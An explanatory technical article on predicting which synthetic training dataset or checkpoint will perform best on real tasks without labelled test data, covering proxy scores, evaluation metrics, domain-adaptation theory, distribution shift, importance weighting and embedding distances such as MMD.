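# Predicting which training option will work best on real tasks without labelled test data

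## The problem: choosing a training option without real labels

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model on test data, which consists of real inputs paired with correct answers (labels). A developer choosing between several ways to train a model may have some real inputs but no labels, often because labelling takes expert time. Researchers have proposed many scores for predicting, without labels, which option will do best.

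A company that wants its staff to question a database in plain English needs a text-to-SQL model, which turns a question such as "which branches lost customers last spring?" into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Suppose its team has five synthetic training datasets to choose from, all with questions and queries written by programs or language models. The team also has a few dozen real questions from staff, but nobody has written the correct queries for them. Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) describe a similar situation in *Learning to Evaluate*, and say that labelling would take domain experts and weeks of effort. Even then, the labels might be wrong. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had SQL experts audit two widely used test sets, and found errors in 52.8% of the examples in one and 62.8% of those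 they could check in the other.

A bad choice can be worse than no training at all. In *RingSQL*, Sterbentz, Cushing and colleagues (2026) trained the same models on five synthetic text-to-SQL datasets with the same recipe. One of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, averaged 53.9% across six test sets before this training. The best dataset raised that to 57.5%, but the other four lowered it, in the worst case to 46.8%. A team picking one of these datasets at random would probably have made the model worse.

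### The formal statement

A *candidate* is one of the training options being compared. It is usually a dataset, but it can also be a trained model or a checkpoint, which is a copy of a model saved partway through training. The *reference sample* is the set of unlabelled real inputs, here the staff questions. *Real-task performance* is the score a trained model would get on real inputs if someone knew the correct answers. For text-to-SQL, it is normally the share of questions for which the model's query returns the right result. A *proxy score* is a number that a developer computes without real-task labels and uses to predict real-task performance.

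Chen and Zhong (2025), in *SynQuE*, the benchmark that formalised the ranking problem, put these pieces together roughly as follows. There are K candidate datasets, D₁ to D_K. Training on dataset D_k gives a model f_k. Write M(f_k, E) for that model's performance on labelled real data E, and U for the reference sample. The team wants the candidate with the highest M, but it has no E, and it would rather not train K models to find out. It therefore looks for a function Q(D_k, U) that it can compute and that puts the candidates in the same order:

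Q(D_i, U) > Q(D_j, U) whenever M(f_i, E) > M(f_j, E).

Chen and Zhong require only that a higher Q make a higher M more likely. They also keep U small. Their three text-to-SQL databases came with 60, 69 and 164 real questions, and their main results use 30 of them for scoring.

One difficulty is that M depends on the model and the training recipe, while Q depends only on the data. Sterbentz and colleagues found that SynSQL-Complex, a dataset of complex queries, was the worst of the five datasets for Llama-3.2-3B but the second best for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A score computed only from the datasets and the reference sample ranks the datasets the same way for both models, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

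### Ranking before training and estimating accuracy afterwards

Researchers use similar tools to answer two different questions: which dataset to train on, and how accurate an already trained model will be on new, unlabelled inputs.

Ranking datasets before training requires the candidates, the reference sample and, usually, a pretrained model that can process both. The ranking takes little compute. Chen and Zhong report that computing a distance-based score for 32 datasets took 19 seconds once they had converted the data to vectors, and that a score based on a large language model took about 15 seconds per dataset on one high-end GPU. By comparison, each training run in the RingSQL experiments used four such GPUs for 1,000 steps.

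To estimate accuracy after training, a developer must first pay to train every model, then run each one on the reference sample. This provides evidence about each model's behaviour, including which answers it gives, how confident it is and whether other models agree. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) separates two versions of the task. The first is estimating one fixed model's accuracy on several unlabelled datasets, as a hospital might want to do with data from new sites. The second, which applies to choosing a training option, is ranking several trained models on one unlabelled dataset. A method that works for the first may not work for the second, because a score can track changes in a single model's accuracy and still compare different models poorly.

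Many of these methods still need labels, though not from the real task. The method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) requires labelled validation data similar to the model's training data. Synthetic datasets easily meet this requirement because they come with answers. The requirement in *Operadic consistency* (2026) is harder to meet. A single score computed from a language model's own outputs predicts its accuracy to within 3.0 percentage points on average, but only after calibration using eleven other models whose accuracy on the same dataset is already known. The company with no correct queries for its staff questions cannot do this calibration. Pham and colleagues try to reuse labelled data for new models. They learn from a pool of reference models and many labelled datasets how accuracy changes with the data, then apply what they learned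 to a new model.

Checkpoints take less compute to produce than other sets of candidates, because they all come from one training run. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a median gap of 3.5 points between the best and worst checkpoints of a run. One of the scores they test is how often a checkpoint gives the most common answer among all the checkpoints of its run, which requires only inputs.

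Another option is to collect a few labels. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, argue that only test data from the real distribution can reliably show whether a synthetic dataset helps. Their procedure trains one model with the synthetic data and one without, compares the two on batches of labelled real examples, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. This reduces the number of labels needed, but not the number of training runs. Proxy scores look most useful when there are too many candidates to train, or when even a few dozen labels can't be obtained.

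### Embeddings and kinds of shift

Most proxy scores cannot work on raw text or images, so they start with an *encoder*, a fixed model that turns each input into a list of numbers, or vector, called its *embedding*. A good encoder places inputs with similar meanings close together. "Who were our biggest buyers last year?" and "List the top customers by 2025 spending" share almost no words, but their embeddings should be close to each other and far from that of a question about parking permits. A developer can then use the embeddings to measure how far a synthetic dataset lies from the reference sample, though the score can only detect differences that the embeddings capture.

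The data a model trains on are the *source*, and the real data it will face are the *target*. *Distribution shift* is any difference between their distributions. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car because it had learned to recognize the simple texture the engine used for every roadside.

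Two special cases matter because each holds something fixed. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for a given input does not. For example, a model might be trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used only on cartoons. The pictures are different, but a picture of a cat still counts as a cat. In symbols, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same, where x is the input and y is its answer.

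In *label shift*, the class frequencies, P(y), change but what each class looks like, P(x | y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a hypothetical model that learns to spot pneumonia from X-rays when 0.1% of patients have it. In January the model starts flagging 5% of patients. Infected lungs look the same on X-rays as they did before, but there are more of them. A cough is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month and much stronger evidence during an outbreak. The probability of pneumonia given a symptom therefore changes, so it would be wrong to assume covariate shift.

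Real changes may not fit either pattern. The company's staff may use "active customer" for someone who bought within 90 days, while a synthetic dataset uses it for anyone with an open account. The same question then has a different correct query in each case, and unlabelled questions alone cannot show the difference.

### How to tell whether a proxy works

To test a proxy, researchers take candidates whose real performance they can measure, compute the proxy without using those measurements, and compare the proxy values with the measured performance. The RingSQL results can serve as an example. Among other descriptors, Sterbentz and colleagues report each dataset's vocabulary diversity as MATTR, the share of distinct words in a sliding window of text. MATTR can stand in for a simple proxy, although they do not offer it as a predictor and it does not use a reference sample. The accuracies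 are averages over four models and six test sets.

| Candidate | Diversity (proxy) | Proxy rank | Accuracy after training | True rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RingSQL | 0.766 | 2 | 69.8% | 1 |
| SQLFlow | 0.813 | 1 | 67.7% | 2 |
| SynSQL-Complex | 0.756 | 4 | 66.0% | 3 |
| SynSQL-Uniform | 0.763 | 3 | 65.2% | 4 |
| SENSE | 0.736 | 5 | 64.4% | 5 |

*Spearman correlation* measures how nearly two lists share an order. It runs from −1 for exactly reversed to 1 for identical, with values near 0 where the orders have little to do with each other. If d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks and there are no ties, the formula is

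ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / K(K² − 1).

The proxy swaps first with second and third with fourth, so four candidates are off by one place, which gives a rank correlation of ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. This is high, but with only five candidates a random order scores at least as high about one time in fifteen.

*Pearson correlation* measures how nearly the numbers themselves follow a straight line. With q for the proxy scores, m for the true performances and a bar for an average, it is

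r = Σ(q − q̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(q − q̄)² · Σ(m − m̄)²).

Here it is only 0.52. SQLFlow is by far the most diverse, but RingSQL is clearly the best, with almost exactly average diversity.

*Selection gain* measures what the team most wants to know, which is how much using the proxy helps. Neither correlation measures this. Selection gain is the true performance of the candidates the proxy picks, minus the average over all candidates. The average in the table is 66.6%. Picking SQLFlow, the proxy's top choice, gains 1.0 point, while picking RingSQL would have gained 3.2. So this proxy captures about a third of the available gain, even with a rank correlation of 0.8.

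The answer also depends on how many of a proxy's picks are counted. Chen and Zhong average over its top three datasets. By that rule the diversity score again gains 1.0 point, but the maximum possible gain is only 1.2, so the proxy looks excellent. The rule doesn't penalize its mistake about first place, because RingSQL is still in the top three. For a team that will train on one dataset, the top-one figure is less misleading.

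A proxy can beat the average candidate without beating a sensible default. These four models averaged 67.2% with no extra training, which is higher than the average candidate. Most of SQLFlow's gain over the average candidate therefore only recovers the models' starting performance, and about half a point is improvement. Chang and colleagues measure gain against the final checkpoint instead of the average one, because a developer could keep the final checkpoint without any selection.

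Work on estimating accuracy normally uses *mean absolute error*, the average size of the gap between predicted and true performance. *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) averages this gap over a collection of test datasets. The diversity score isn't a predicted accuracy, so it has to be converted into one before its error can be measured. Low error is also neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing the best dataset. A method that predicted 66.6% for all five datasets would have an error of just 1.7 points but would be useless for choosing between them. One that overrated every dataset by exactly 5 points would always choose correctly despite its larger error.

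All of these measures treat the true performance as known, but the benchmark labels used to calculate it can be wrong. Jin and colleagues corrected the errors in 100 questions from BIRD, one of the benchmarks used in the RingSQL experiments, and re-tested 16 text-to-SQL systems. Some systems moved by up to nine places. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of only 0.32 with the old one, so a proxy that matched the old ranking perfectly would have predicted the new one poorly.

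## What unlabelled data can and cannot determine

A reference sample contains no correct answers, so every proxy score depends on an assumption about how the real answers relate to those in the training data. A few theoretical results make these assumptions explicit and show how inaccurate a score can be when the assumptions are false.

### The domain-adaptation bound

The usual theoretical reason for preferring training data that resemble the real inputs comes from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one kind of data and then work on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, published a first version in 2006, which assumed that one labelling rule held for both kinds of data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped that assumption. Their result covers binary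 classification, where every answer is 0 or 1. Let h be a classifier from some family H, such as all linear classifiers, and write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for its error rates on the source and the target. Then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The source error, ε_S(h), is easy to measure on labelled synthetic data.

The divergence, d(S, T), compares only the source and target inputs. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs in H. Estimating it requires no labels, because it only involves comparing classifiers with each other. The divergence depends on H as well as on the data, because a richer family can detect more differences between source and target inputs.

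The last term, λ, is the combined error ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*), where h* is the classifier in H that makes this sum smallest. It is small only if one classifier can do well on both the source and the target. If "active customer" means one thing to the company's staff and another in a synthetic dataset, no model can answer the same question correctly for both.

The proof takes three steps. First, when h is wrong on a target input, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so h's target error is at most h*'s target error plus their disagreement rate on the target. Second, that rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus half the divergence. Third, they can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

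If λ is small, a candidate with low source error and inputs close to the reference sample must have low target error. In 2006 Ben-David and colleagues expected λ to be small in most realistic problems if H was rich enough. Chen and Zhong use the bound to justify ranking synthetic datasets by two distance scores, maximum mean discrepancy and proxy A-distance, which measures how easily a classifier can tell synthetic inputs from real ones. They argue that this ranking "mathematically targets the upper bound" on real-task error. But their version of the bound leaves out λ, and the ranking also leaves out source error.

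### Why the closest dataset may not be the best

An upper bound on each candidate's error doesn't rank the candidates. If the bound is 30% for one candidate and 50% for another, the true errors could still be 25% and 10%.

In practice the bound is often too loose to guarantee anything. With m unlabelled inputs from each side, the 2010 theorem adds a term for sampling error,

4 √((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

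where v measures the complexity of H (its VC dimension) and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With 30 real inputs, as in Chen and Zhong's main results, the simplest useful family (v = 1) and δ = 5%, this term is about 2.5, although no error rate can exceed 1. It takes roughly 42,000 inputs from each side to bring it down to 0.1. There is also a problem with the divergence estimate. Ben-David and colleagues estimated it in 2010 by training a classifier to separate the two datasets, and they note that this gives a lower bound on the divergence, where a valid guarantee would require an upper one.

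They used the theory as a rough guide instead, and it worked fairly well in their experiments. They trained each classifier to tell positive from negative reviews of one type of product, then tested it on clothing reviews. Error was higher when the training products were more distant from clothing. This was a favourable case, since words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware, and the researchers judged λ small enough to ignore.

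Source error can differ greatly between options with similar distances. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues trained a model to tag words as nouns, verbs and so on in the *Wall Street Journal*, and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the original word features, the distance between the two kinds of text was 1.796, close to the maximum of 2, and the model mistagged 25.3% of the target words. Randomly compressing the features to 200 numbers cut the distance to 0.223 but raised the error to 56.1%, because it also lost information needed for tagging. A method designed to match related words across the two domains gave almost the same distance, 0.211, but an error of 21.6%, about 35 points lower. The loss on the source labels would have distinguished the two options, since it was 0.254 for random compression and 0.07 for the designed method. The experiment compared encodings of one dataset, but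 a synthetic dataset with realistic questions and contradictory queries could also combine a small distance with a high source error.

The hardest term to deal with is λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that λ can be close to 1 even when the inputs are nearly indistinguishable and covariate shift holds. In a simplified version of its example, the source contains the odd numbers from 1 to 99, where the correct answer is always 0, and the target contains the even numbers from 0 to 98, where it is always 1. No number has two different answers, so covariate shift holds. The classifiers in H predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Any interval contains nearly the same share of each dataset, so half the divergence is only 0.02. But a classifier with no source errors must predict 0 for every number from 1 upwards, so it gets at least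 98% of the target wrong, and λ is 0.98.

An encoder can also make λ large by discarding the wrong information. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is 1 in the upper half of that range. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 1 in the lower half. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ is always right on both. But if an encoder adds 1 to every negative number and subtracts 1 from every positive one, both datasets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The distance between them is then zero, but their correct answers are opposite at every point. Any classifier that uses the encoded inputs has source and target error rates that add up to 100%, so reducing its source error increases its target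 error by the same amount.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves that when class frequencies differ between the source and target, and an encoder makes the two sets of inputs look identical, a classifier with no source error must make errors on the target. The minimum target error grows with the difference in class frequencies.

Nobody can calculate λ without target labels, because it includes h*'s target error. Ben-David and colleagues remark that a developer with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. The general bound in *ODD* (2025) still contains λ.

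A large λ doesn't guarantee failure either. If a faulty program flips 30% of the answers in a synthetic dataset at random, even the correct rule has a source error of about 30%, so λ is about 0.3. With enough data, a model could still learn the correct rule and make no errors on the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, therefore overstates the bound when it concludes that matching the inputs cannot make target error small if the best shared classifier is bad.

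### When unlabelled data determine accuracy

Because the bound has weaknesses, a better method might exist that uses the same data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues examined this possibility in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume perfect knowledge of the source distribution, including its labels, and of the distribution of target inputs, which is far more than any developer has. A quantity is "identifiable" if only one value fits everything known, and the target's label rule, P(y | x), is the probability of each answer given an input. Without further assumptions, even this perfect knowledge makes an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target identifiable if and only if the label rule is identifiable.

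Anyone who knows the target inputs and the label rule can work out how often any classifier will be wrong. But if two different label rules both fit the known facts, no method that uses only those facts can correctly estimate the error of every classifier. One counterexample is a classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first rule gives answer 1 a higher probability than the second rule does, and predicts 1 wherever the first rule gives it a lower probability. Wherever the rules differ, this classifier is wrong more often under the first rule, so its total error is higher under that rule. The method must return the same estimate in both cases, so its estimate must be wrong in at least one of them.

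Therefore, no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. This includes average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues propose in the same paper and which estimates accuracy from how confident a model is on the unlabelled inputs. The proof uses a classifier chosen to exploit the difference between the two rules. A team's real candidates may be less affected by that difference, but the team needs a reason to believe that they are.

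More unlabelled inputs would not help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for classifiers that return a list of plausible answers instead of a single one. The proof uses two targets with identical inputs, one of which has a certain class in a region where the other doesn't. A method without target labels must treat the two alike, so to cover that class reliably in one target, it has to return needlessly long lists in the other. A labelled sample from the target solves the problem, though halving the permitted error in the classifier's cut-offs takes about four times as many labels.

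### One unlabelled sample, two error rates

A small example shows how much can depend on the assumption. Inputs come in two types, A and B, and the source has 500 of each. A classifier predicts 0 on every A and 1 on every B. On the source, it is wrong on 10% of the As and 20% of the Bs, so its source error is 15%. The unlabelled target is 80% type A.

Under covariate shift, only the mix of As and Bs has changed, so the classifier is still wrong on 10% of As and 20% of Bs. Its target error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%.

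Under label shift, the mix of types within each class stays the same. Of the 500 As in the source, 450 have the answer 0 and 50 have the answer 1. Of the 500 Bs, 100 have the answer 0 and 400 have the answer 1. So 450 of the 550 zeros are type A (81.8%), as are 50 of the 450 ones (11.1%). These two percentages must also hold in the target. If q is the share of target inputs whose answer is 0, then

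0.818q + 0.111(1 − q) = 0.80,

which gives q = 97.4%. The classifier is wrong on zeros of type B, which make up 0.974 × 18.2% = 17.7% of the target, and on ones of type A, which make up 0.026 × 11.1% = 0.3%. Its target error is 18%.

| In the target | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs whose correct answer is 0 | 76% | 97.4% |
| Classifier's error on type A | 10% | 0.4% |
| Classifier's error on type B | 20% | 88.6% |
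| Classifier's overall error | 12% | 18% |
| Error of a model that always predicts 0 | 24% | 2.6% |

The same unlabelled data therefore support opposite conclusions. The classifier does better on the target than on the source under covariate shift, but worse under label shift. The ranking of candidate models can also reverse. A model that always predicts 0 has twice the classifier's error under covariate shift, but about a seventh of the classifier's error under label shift.

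The bound holds in both cases but doesn't help the team choose between them, because it differs only in λ, which the team cannot observe. With all four possible classifiers in H, half the divergence is 0.3, the change in the share of type A. λ is 0.27 under covariate shift and 0.33 under label shift, so the classifier's target error is at most 72% under covariate shift and 78% under label shift.

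Unlabelled data show that the two models disagree only on type B inputs, which make up 20% of the target, so their accuracies can't differ by more than 20 points. The team could also rule out label shift if the target were 90% type A, because no mixture of the two classes can contain more than 81.8% type A. Covariate shift is harder to rule out because it allows any mix of the input types found in the source. If both the class frequencies and the mix of input types within each class can change, a target that is 80% type A is compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100%.

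### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* gives the correct error rate in both cases, provided the team knows which case it is in. It counts each labelled source example more or less heavily, according to how much more or less common such examples are in the target. In general,

ε_T(h) = average over source examples of w(x, y) × [1 if h(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0],

with w(x, y) = P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y). Computing this ratio directly requires target labels, but each assumption simplifies it. Under covariate shift it becomes P_T(x) / P_S(x), which depends only on inputs. Under label shift it becomes P_T(y) / P_S(y), which depends only on class frequencies.

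In the example, the classifier's errors on type A make up 5% of the source and those on type B make up 10%. The covariate-shift weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for As and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for Bs, so the covariate-shift estimate of the error is 1.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 12%. The label-shift weights are 0.974/0.55 = 1.77 for zeros and 0.026/0.45 = 0.057 for ones. Since the errors on type A are all ones and those on type B are all zeros, the label-shift estimate is 0.057 × 5% + 1.77 × 10% = 18%.

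The choice of weights matters much more here than sampling error. In a reference sample of 30, the observed share of type A would typically be off by about 7 points, which would change either estimate by less than one point.

To find the label-shift weights, a team must estimate the target's class frequencies without labels. The equation for q does this. It is a simple case of Lipton and colleagues' method, which infers class frequencies from how often a classifier predicts each class. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) extends this method to groups whose class frequencies change by different amounts. A team can still determine target error from each group's size, its source error rates and its estimated class frequencies in the target.

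Unlabelled data can reveal a change in class frequencies only if the inputs differ between classes. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, points out that if inputs and answers are unrelated in the source data, a change in class frequencies does not affect the distribution of inputs. No amount of unlabelled data is then enough to detect the change. When inputs and answers are weakly related, the inputs contain some information about the change, but too little to estimate it accurately from a sample of realistic size.

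Choi also tests a more flexible approach that lets both the input mix and the label rule change within a specified family of shifts. His methods output ranges or sets of plausible answers. When the assumed family was right and the inputs were informative, adjusting the model's predictions as well as the weights shortened the ranges by about 30%, and they still contained the truth about as often as intended. In other synthetic tests, the same adjustment made the sets miss the truth much too often. Choi says it is an open problem how to decide when to use the adjustment without target labels.

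Even when its assumption holds, importance weighting can be very noisy. If a kind of question makes up 40% of the reference sample but 1% of a synthetic dataset, each synthetic example of that kind gets a weight of 40. A held-out set of 100 synthetic examples would contain about one of that kind, and the estimated accuracy would change by 40 points depending on whether the model got it right. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes this high variance, and that importance weighting cannot be used where the source doesn't cover the target. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that guarantees for training under covariate shift require either strong prior knowledge or impractically large samples.

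Weighting the training data can also make a model worse. Ben-David and colleagues construct pairs of tasks that a developer cannot tell apart without target labels. Reweighting greatly improves the model on one task in each pair and badly harms it on the other.

With several candidate datasets, the covariate shift assumption has to hold for each one. It can't hold for both if two datasets define "active customer" differently. Reweighting each dataset to match the staff's questions would estimate how well the model trained on it answers them by that dataset's own definition, so both models could score well.

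### When the population and the data both change

Covariate shift and label shift both assume that inputs are recorded in the same way as before. But a chat tool that cut off long messages could make a company's staff appear to ask short questions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the population changes and the recorded data become faulty at the same time.

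The main example is a music-streaming service with a model that predicts which customers will cancel. Recorded listening can fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It can also fall because a failed database join fills in zeros for active listeners, which doesn't affect their risk of cancelling. The researchers simulated each situation separately and then both together. In each case they estimated the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, in three ways: by assuming no change, by importance weighting, and by optimal transport, which matches each new record to a similar old one and copies its label. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

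| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded data (failed join) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held, but did worse than assuming no change when its assumption failed. When both changes occurred at once, assuming no change gave the best of the three estimates.

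Leest and colleagues propose handling the two changes separately. Their method first reproduces the known fault in old, labelled data, for instance by blanking the same field at the same rate. It then applies importance weights based only on information that the fault didn't affect. Across twelve benchmark datasets with simulated missing data, its accuracy estimates were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for ordinary importance weighting, 3.4 for assuming no change and 5.8 for optimal transport. However, assuming no change gave a slightly more accurate estimate of the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing data.

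In these tests the researchers had introduced the faults themselves, so they knew what to reproduce. A real team would first have to find the faults, using records such as logs of failed joins, because it could not tell from the inputs alone whether the customers or the database had changed. The method also misses some changes even when it accounts for every known fault. In a twelve-week simulation with the streaming data, it missed a sharp drop in the model's performance in week 8, when the observed cancellation rate nearly doubled.

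## Distances between embedded datasets

Distance scores rank candidate datasets by how close their inputs are to the reference sample. They leave out two terms of the domain-adaptation bound, source error and λ, so they work best when those terms vary little between candidates. Even then, the choice of encoder or distance measure can change which dataset a team picks.

### From raw data to a ranking

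To rank the candidates, the developer first uses an encoder to turn every input into a vector. Chen and Zhong used gte-Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a language model adapted to produce embeddings, for text, and a similar model called E5-V for images. All the candidates and the reference sample must go through the same encoder, because vectors from different encoders are not comparable. Second, the developer draws a random sample from each large dataset, because some distances compare every item in one dataset with every item in the other, and even two samples of 5,000 require 25 million comparisons. Third, the developer uses a formula to calculate the distance between each candidate's vectors and the reference sample's vectors as a single number. Finally, the developer sorts the candidates by distance, smallest first. Chen and Zhong negate the distance so that a higher score is better.

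The company's team would embed only the questions in each synthetic dataset, since its staff's questions have no queries to compare with.

### Three ways to measure distance

The simplest distance compares averages. If μ_S is a candidate's average vector and μ_T is the reference sample's, the squared difference of means is

‖μ_S − μ_T‖².

This ignores how spread out the inputs are. A dataset containing a thousand copies of one typical question could get a nearly perfect score.

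*Fréchet distance* also compares spread. It uses each dataset's mean and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together:

FD(S, T) = ‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. When embeddings have only one coordinate, this reduces to (μ_S − μ_T)² + (s_S − s_T)², where s is the standard deviation. Fréchet distance can still miss differences in shape. If two datasets have the same mean and covariance, it is zero, even if one dataset forms a single cloud and the other forms several separate clusters.

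*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares the averages of a longer list of features calculated from the embeddings. If φ(x) is the list of features for x, then

MMD²(S, T) = ‖average of φ(s) − average of φ(t)‖²,

where s runs over the candidate's items and t over the real ones. With the features x and x², for example, MMD compares the average value and the average square, so it can detect a difference in spread.

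Suppose an encoder maps each question to a single number that roughly measures its difficulty. The real questions are {0, 2}, one easy and one hard. Candidate A is {1, 1}, two medium questions. Candidate B is {0, 2.4}, an easy question and a hard one that is slightly harder than the real one.

The real mean is 1, A's mean is 1 and B's is 1.2. The squared difference from the real mean is therefore 0 for A and 0.04 for B, so the team would pick A.

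The standard deviations are 1 for the real questions, 0 for A and 1.2 for B. A's Fréchet distance is 0² + 1² = 1 and B's is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, so the team would now pick B.

For MMD with features x and x², the average features are (1, 2) for the real questions, (1, 1) for A and (1.2, 2.88) for B. MMD² is 0² + 1² = 1 for A and 0.2² + 0.88² = 0.81 for B, so B is again closer to the real questions, but by a much smaller margin.

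All three calculations use the same data and the same encoder. B looks like the better training set because it covers both easy and hard questions, but we cannot conclude that from the calculations, since a model might learn to handle both kinds from questions of medium difficulty.

### What a kernel and its bandwidth do

Long lists of features are impractical to write out. A *kernel*, k(x, y), gives the similarity of two items directly. It equals the sum of the products of their features, so the kernel for the features x and x² is xy + x²y². MMD then requires only average similarities:

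MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t).

The first average covers all pairs within the candidate, the second all pairs within the reference sample, and the third all pairs with one item from each. The second average is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the ranking. A candidate therefore does well if its items resemble the real inputs without resembling each other too much, so MMD partly measures diversity.

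The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²),

where h is the *bandwidth*. It sets how far apart two items can be and still count as similar. With a bandwidth of 1, identical items have a similarity of 1, items one unit apart have a similarity of 0.61, and items three units apart have a similarity of 0.01. With unlimited data, the MMD from a Gaussian kernel is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical.

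In the example, with a bandwidth of 1, A is more similar to the real questions than B is, averaging 0.61 against 0.53. B still has the smaller distance because A's two questions are identical, which gives A a self-similarity of 1, compared with 0.53 for B.

| Distance from the real values {0, 2} | A = {1, 1} | B = {0, 2.4} | Closer candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference of means | 0 | 0.04 | A |
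| Fréchet distance | 1 | 0.08 | B |
| MMD², features x and x² | 1 | 0.81 | B |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.35 | 0.04 | B |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 10 | 0.00007 | 0.00040 | A |

The last row shows that the bandwidth alone can reverse the choice. When the bandwidth is very large, all similarities are close to 1, and MMD² is roughly the squared difference of means divided by h². Differences in spread have almost no effect, so A is chosen again. When the bandwidth is very small, each item is similar only to itself. If no two items are identical, MMD² is then about 1/m + 1/n for samples of m and n items, so candidates of equal size tie. *HyperNSDE* (2026), which uses MMD to compare real and synthetic patient records, also warns about a bandwidth that poorly matches the scale of the data.

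MMD can also serve as a significance test, but this is less useful for choosing a dataset. *CondRelBench* (2026) compares PubMed, Reddit and synthetic text. Its test repeatedly shuffles the items between two sources and checks how often the shuffled groups are as far apart as the original ones. All three pairs differed significantly, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.003. Synthetic data rarely match real data exactly, so a team would probably get a similar result for all its candidates and would still need the distances to rank them.

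### The Distributional Alignment Score

In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use MMD to rank datasets for fine-tuning language models. Their Distributional Alignment Score (DAS) is the negative MMD between a candidate dataset and a public training dataset from the same field, which stands in for a sample of real inputs. For example, the stand-in is ReasonMed for medicine and ODA-Math-460k for mathematics. They used stand-ins because they were working with public benchmarks, and comparing candidates with the test questions would have let test data influence the choice of training data.

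To calculate the score, they randomly sample 5,000 items from each dataset and use Qwen3-Embedding-8B to turn each item into a vector of 4,096 numbers. They then compute MMD with a Gaussian kernel, always using a bandwidth of 1.0 so that candidates' scores are comparable. Scoring a candidate took about five minutes on average.

Their argument for using a stand-in relies on the triangle inequality. If C is the candidate, P the stand-in and T the true target, then

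d(C, T) ≤ d(C, P) + d(P, T).

So if the stand-in is close to the target, a candidate close to the stand-in must be fairly close to the target. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee the correct ranking. Using the stand-in instead of the target can change each candidate's distance by up to d(P, T) in either direction, so the order of two candidates is certain only if their distances to the stand-in differ by more than twice d(P, T).

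If the stand-in is far from the target, the score may favour the wrong dataset. Suppose the target is at 0 on a line, the stand-in is at 3, and the candidates are at 1 and 4. DAS would choose the candidate at 4 because it is closer to the stand-in, even though the candidate at 1 is closer to the target.

A mismatch between the stand-in dataset and the test benchmarks may explain why DAS tracked real results much less closely in law than in mathematics, science or medicine. The stand-in, DISC-Law-SFT, comes from a project on Chinese law, while the two benchmarks, LegalBench and LexGLUE, are in English. Liang and colleagues offer other explanations for the weak results in law and finance. Each field had only one candidate from within the field and seven from outside it, which left little variation to rank. They also suspect that general-purpose embeddings represent professional conventions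 poorly.

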